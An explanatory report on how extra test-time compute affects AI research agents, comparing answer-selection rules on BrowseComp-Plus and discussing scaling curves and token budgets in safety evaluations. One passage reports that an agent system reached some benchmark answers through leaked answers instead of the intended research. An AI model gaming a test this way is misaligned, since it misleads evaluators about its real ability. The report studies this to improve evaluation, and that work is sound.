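*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on the same four attempts at each question. Its own method, FineVerify, splits a question into separate checks, about 13 for a typical BrowseComp-Plus question. A verifier labels each check as supported, contradicted or not found, and FineVerify chooses the answer with the largest share of supported checks. It stops early if an answer passes every check.

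These are the results on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The last row is calculated from the published accuracies and the rate at which each method chose a right answer when there was one.

| Rule, with four attempts | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, for comparison | 49.5% | 60.5% |
| Majority voting | 49.5% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted voting | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Best-of-N, agent's own confidence | 59.5% | 63.5% |
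| Best-of-N, one overall verifier score | 58.0% | 63.0% |
| Model reads all four answers and writes a final one | 59.5% | 66.5% |
| FineVerify | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| Pass@4 | 61% | 70% |

For GPT-5-mini, the biggest difference is between majority voting, which did not improve accuracy, and the other methods. The methods that use confidence or checks scored within three points (six questions) of each other, and their 95% confidence intervals are about 13 points wide. FineVerify beat best-of-N by one point (two questions), but it cost $0.44 per question instead of $0.34, and the extra ten cents would have paid for about one more attempt.

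The overall verifier score follows the method of Zeng's group, and it did slightly worse here than the agent's own confidence, which needs no extra searching. The group compared its verifier only with majority voting, so some of the gain it found might have been possible using the agent's confidence alone, though GLM-4.5 may be worse than these newer models at judging its own answers.

With FineVerify, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 70.0% with 16 attempts, while majority voting stayed almost flat and best-of-N levelled off. Best-of-N probably levelled off partly because one very confident mistake is enough to make it choose the wrong answer. If each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of scoring higher than the right answer, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three wrong attempts and 54% with 15. FineVerify's separate checks make such mistakes less likely, because a wrong answer has to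 pass every check to get a perfect score.

Wrong answers still pass many of the checks. In a small sample, the verifier marked 43% of the checks on GPT-5-mini's wrong answers as supported, and 81% of those on Gemini-3-flash's. Missing evidence therefore has to count against an answer. When the researchers treated "not found" as a pass, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, almost back to its accuracy with a single attempt.

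Zhao, Chen and their co-authors had also used FineVerify to find and correct ten faulty questions in this sample, a step that could have favoured their method. When they repeated the comparison on 150 uncorrected questions, the order was similar to that in the main test. FineVerify scored 64.0%, best-of-N 62.7% and majority voting 56.0%. FineVerify's lead over best-of-N was again only two questions.

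OpenAI's finding that best-of-N worked best for Deep Research fits this evidence fairly well. Best-of-N takes little compute and beat majority voting in all of these direct comparisons, but Gemini-3-flash's results show that it isn't always better than weighted voting. A verifier is most useful when there are many candidate answers and checking them is much easier than finding them.

None of these rules can score above Pass@K, except the one in which a model writes a new answer. A system that combines evidence from different attempts can exceed it. For the lighthouse question, one agent might find the poet and another the cheese, and together they could identify a lighthouse that neither would have named alone. ArcticSwarm lets agents post their findings to a shared board, but keeps some from reading it while they search so that they don't all follow the same early guess. It scored 82.6%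 on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 62.5% for a majority vote of 20 separate attempts that used the same number of tokens. Yoon and colleagues report that ArcticSwarm correctly answered 41% of the 174 questions that none of those 20 attempts solved.

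## What does the result show about test-time compute in general?

BrowseComp is one of many benchmarks on which models score higher with more test-time compute. Researchers have used results like these to argue that test-time compute can substitute for a larger or better-trained model, that the gains are regular enough to forecast, and that a capability score means little unless the compute budget is also known. The last claim has the best support, while the other two depend on conditions that BrowseComp meets unusually well.

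### Can more compute replace a better model?

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), an influential early paper, showed that a small model with extra test-time compute could outperform a model 14 times larger when both used the same total computation. This held for problems the small model already solved some of the time. The best way to spend the compute also depended on the problem's difficulty, and adjusting for difficulty was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N.

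More attempts can't help an agent that has no chance of solving a question. Deep Research failed some BrowseComp questions on all 64 attempts, and a better model might have been the only way to solve them.

Another version of the argument compares test-time compute with further training. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute would typically take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), traces the estimate mainly to a chart that OpenAI published with o1. The chart shows accuracy on a maths competition rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more test-time compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more training. Each tenfold increase in training therefore raised accuracy by roughly half as much,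 so the same gain would take about 10,000 times more training.

Epoch AI doubts the exact ratio because the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and because better training methods can steepen the curve. Even if the ratio is right, a developer pays for training once but for test-time compute on every question. If $10 million of extra training helps as much as $1 of extra searching per question, training becomes cheaper after 10 million questions.

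Good training can also make up for a model's small size. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter research agent in simulated search environments, and it performed on par with general models nearly 100 times larger.

A bigger problem for the substitution argument is that better models tend to get more out of extra compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, and used data from two cybersecurity tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within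 the 100-million-token budget, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

Similarly, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gained from a higher token cap in Anthropic's BrowseComp experiment, but Sonnet 4.5 did not. A moderately weaker model can therefore make up the difference with extra compute on questions it is able to answer, but much of the benefit comes from training that lets a model use the compute well.

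### Why repeated attempts give regular curves

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that Pass@K often rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, across up to four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems, one model's score rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. That averages 5.0 points per doubling of attempts, close to the 5.2 points for *Argus* on BrowseComp. The match is probably a coincidence, since the slope depends on the model and the mix of problems.

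Brown and colleagues also fitted a more flexible curve, in which the negative logarithm of Pass@K falls as a power of the number of attempts:

−log(Pass@K) ≈ a × K^(−b)

This is puzzling at first, because the chance of failing any single problem K times in a row falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of difficulty. Let p be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and let f(p) describe how common each value of p is in the benchmark. The share of problems still unsolved after K attempts is then:

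1 − Pass@K = ∫ (1 − p)^K f(p) dp

After many attempts, only problems with a very small p remain, and for these (1 − p)^K is close to e^(−Kp). If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) when p is small, the unsolved share is about C × Γ(b) × K^(−b), where Γ(b) is constant for a given b. Once Pass@K is near 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the unsolved share, so it follows the same power law. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts if b = 1 and four times as many if b = 0.5.

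Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 maths problems. Each problem's curve was exponential, but the average followed a power law. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, a power law appears only if the benchmark has such a tail of very hard problems.

The 40-attempt experiment on BrowseComp-Plus fits this account well. Pass@K rose much less in the last doubling than in the first, so a straight line fits poorly. But −log(Pass@K) fell by 25% in the first doubling and by 22% in the last, which is close to the constant percentage that a power law predicts. (These percentages are calculated from the published scores.)

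Extending such a curve to 1,000 attempts depends on knowing how many questions the agent solves about once in 1,000 tries, which 40 attempts can't measure directly. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate this number by fitting a distribution to the success rates they can measure. In tests on synthetic data, this method cut the error in the exponent b by about a factor of ten. Its forecast for BrowseComp would still be wrong if some of the unsolved questions had faulty reference answers, because no number of attempts would solve those.

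The forecast also covers only Pass@K. Brown and colleagues point out that for code and formal proofs, where a program can check each answer, a higher Pass@K directly improves performance. A browsing agent has no such program, so its accuracy can level off while Pass@K keeps rising.

The smooth curves for longer attempts may come from a similar mix of tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, though with a lot of variation. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents complete another group of longer tasks. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates this effect from using more compute on the same task. The total cost may rise only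 because agents are doing larger tasks, just as larger tasks cost more when people do them.

### The cost of a straight line

When accuracy rises in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, as it does for *Argus*, each equal gain multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. At *Argus*'s average rate, gaining 10 points takes almost 4 times as much compute, and gaining 30 takes about 55 times as much. Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), where he calls such growth in compute the usual sign of brute force.

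Ord also notes that plain repeated sampling produces nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80% accuracy, so a straight line can't show that a model is searching intelligently. To show that, a developer would have to plot the system next to repeated sampling with the same compute and find a steeper slope or a higher plateau. The published accounts of OpenAI's smooth BrowseComp curve don't include this comparison, but *ArcticSwarm*'s 20-point lead over majority voting comes from one.

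Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, which offsets some of the cost of using more test-time compute. On FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about five a year. At that rate, the fourfold increase in compute that adds ten points would cost no more than the original budget after about a year. A 55-fold increase would take two and a half years to fall to the original budget.

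### Why safety evaluations need to report budgets

Developers and governments use capability tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. If they stop the model too early in a test, they may conclude that it can't do something it could do with a few more dollars of compute.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a hypothetical model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A rise of that size could take the model over a risk threshold. AISI's tests on real models support this concern, since about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher limit cost only about $10.

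The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. In estimates AISI published in July, the best models' time horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend among models from the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

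GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* argues that the shift towards test-time compute may be undermining the assumptions behind rules that depend on training compute. A regulator can measure how much compute went into training a model before its release, but users can later run it with very different amounts.

A model's score at a given token limit can also depend on how many answers it may submit and whether it is told if they are right. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and, in some runs, told them whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone attacking a computer system often gets such feedback, because the attack either works or fails, but someone researching an obscure fact usually doesn't.

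Evaluators also can't raise token budgets forever. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as more of them finish, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that still fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for estimating what a task costs. A test for dangerous capabilities may need a larger budget, since a determined attacker could be willing to pay more.

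### Tasks where extra compute helps less

McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets well beyond those evaluators typically use, and the gains varied widely. The table shows the average gains across six models. The points per doubling are calculated from the published gains. The last column shows how much Pass@10 exceeded Pass@1 when the ten attempts shared a total budget equal to that of the single attempt.

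| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Points per doubling | Gain from splitting into ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K to 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16K to 10M | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 28.3 |

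Some of these figures are not very reliable. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the TerminalBench budget less than doubled. The researchers also gave credit if any submitted answer was right, so the scores are closer to Pass@K than to the accuracy a user would get. Even with this generous scoring, scores on software and medical questions barely rose with longer attempts at these budgets.

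Splitting the budget helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. If browsing agents follow the same trend, a current model may gain less from 64 attempts than OpenAI's model did in 2025.

WebArena, which tests models on using websites such as online shops and content-management systems, is a comparison closer to browsing. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0% with one attempt, and only 74.0% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded (Pass@5). If every task had a 68% chance of success on each attempt, Pass@5 would be 99.7%. The model must therefore succeed on most tasks nearly every time and fail on about a quarter of them nearly every time. Those failures could come from the model's weaknesses or from faults in the tasks, but more attempts do little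 to fix them.

Extra compute can even do harm when an agent uses it to choose each action. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b propose several actions at every step, such as clicking a button or typing into a form, and carry out the one it proposed most often. WebArena-Lite is a smaller version of WebArena, and Online-Mind2Web has longer tasks on real websites.

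| Proposed actions per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On Online-Mind2Web, the agent used 21 times as many tokens and completed a third fewer tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that similar actions with different wording split the vote. Voting can also select a common mistake, as it does with final answers. If an agent chooses the wrong button 60% of the time at a crucial step, a vote among 20 choices will usually pick that button. Tasks take 17 steps on average, and one such error can ruin the whole task.

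The selection rule caused much of the problem. When another call to the same model chose among five proposed actions, accuracy on Online-Mind2Web rose to 27.4%, and combining ten such choices raised it to 30.7%. These are single runs on 300 tasks, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 15.1% and 30.7% is too large to be chance. The experiment doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI combined final answers from complete attempts rather than individual actions.

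### When several agents share a budget

Google researchers Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team of agents does better than one agent with the same computational budget. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, they compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks. In a centralised team, one agent directs the others, while in a decentralised team the agents discuss their findings with each other.

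On BrowseComp-Plus, the decentralised team averaged 34.7% and the single agent 31.8%. The centralised team did no better than the single agent, and independent agents did 35% worse in relative terms. That last result is weak evidence about voting, because the system joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them.

The same designs had much larger effects on other tasks. On financial research, a centralised team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its members could look into filings, news and other sources at the same time. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting items in Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item, while a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages.

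BrowseComp questions fall between these cases. Different agents can investigate different poets or lighthouses, but each clue can change what they should search for next.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower accuracy once a single agent scored above about 45%, but this doesn't hold for every system. Anthropic's multi-agent version of Opus 4.6, in which one agent delegates all the research to others, scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, compared with 83.73% for the best single agent. *ArcticSwarm* also improved on an agent that scored above 50% alone. Neither comparison limited the team to the compute of one ordinary attempt, so the extra compute may explain part of the difference.

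### Leaked answers and a shrinking range

Some answers to BrowseComp questions have leaked onto the web, so an agent can get a question right without doing the intended research. Anthropic first reported 86.81% for its multi-agent system. An improved check then flagged 11 answers that the system had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, the system still got 8 of the 11 right, which lowered its score to 86.57%.

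The correction is tiny, but it covers only the cases found in the recheck, which Anthropic's original check had missed. Leaks could also exaggerate the benefit of compute, since an agent that searches for longer has more chances to find a leaked answer. For the single agent, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring set-up, not the other points on its compute curve. BrowseComp-Plus is less exposed to leaks because its document collection is fixed.

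High scores now limit what BrowseComp can show about test-time compute. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro score about 92% in listings from autumn 2026, which leaves only about 100 of the 1,266 questions unsolved. If accuracy stops rising with more compute at this level, it could be because compute no longer helps or because few solvable questions remain.

Faulty questions further lower the highest accuracy a system can reach. FineVerify found ten, which was 5% of its sample. At that rate, the full benchmark would contain about 63, more than half the number that a system scoring 92% gets wrong.

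Harder benchmarks such as *LoHoSearch* leave more room to measure gains.
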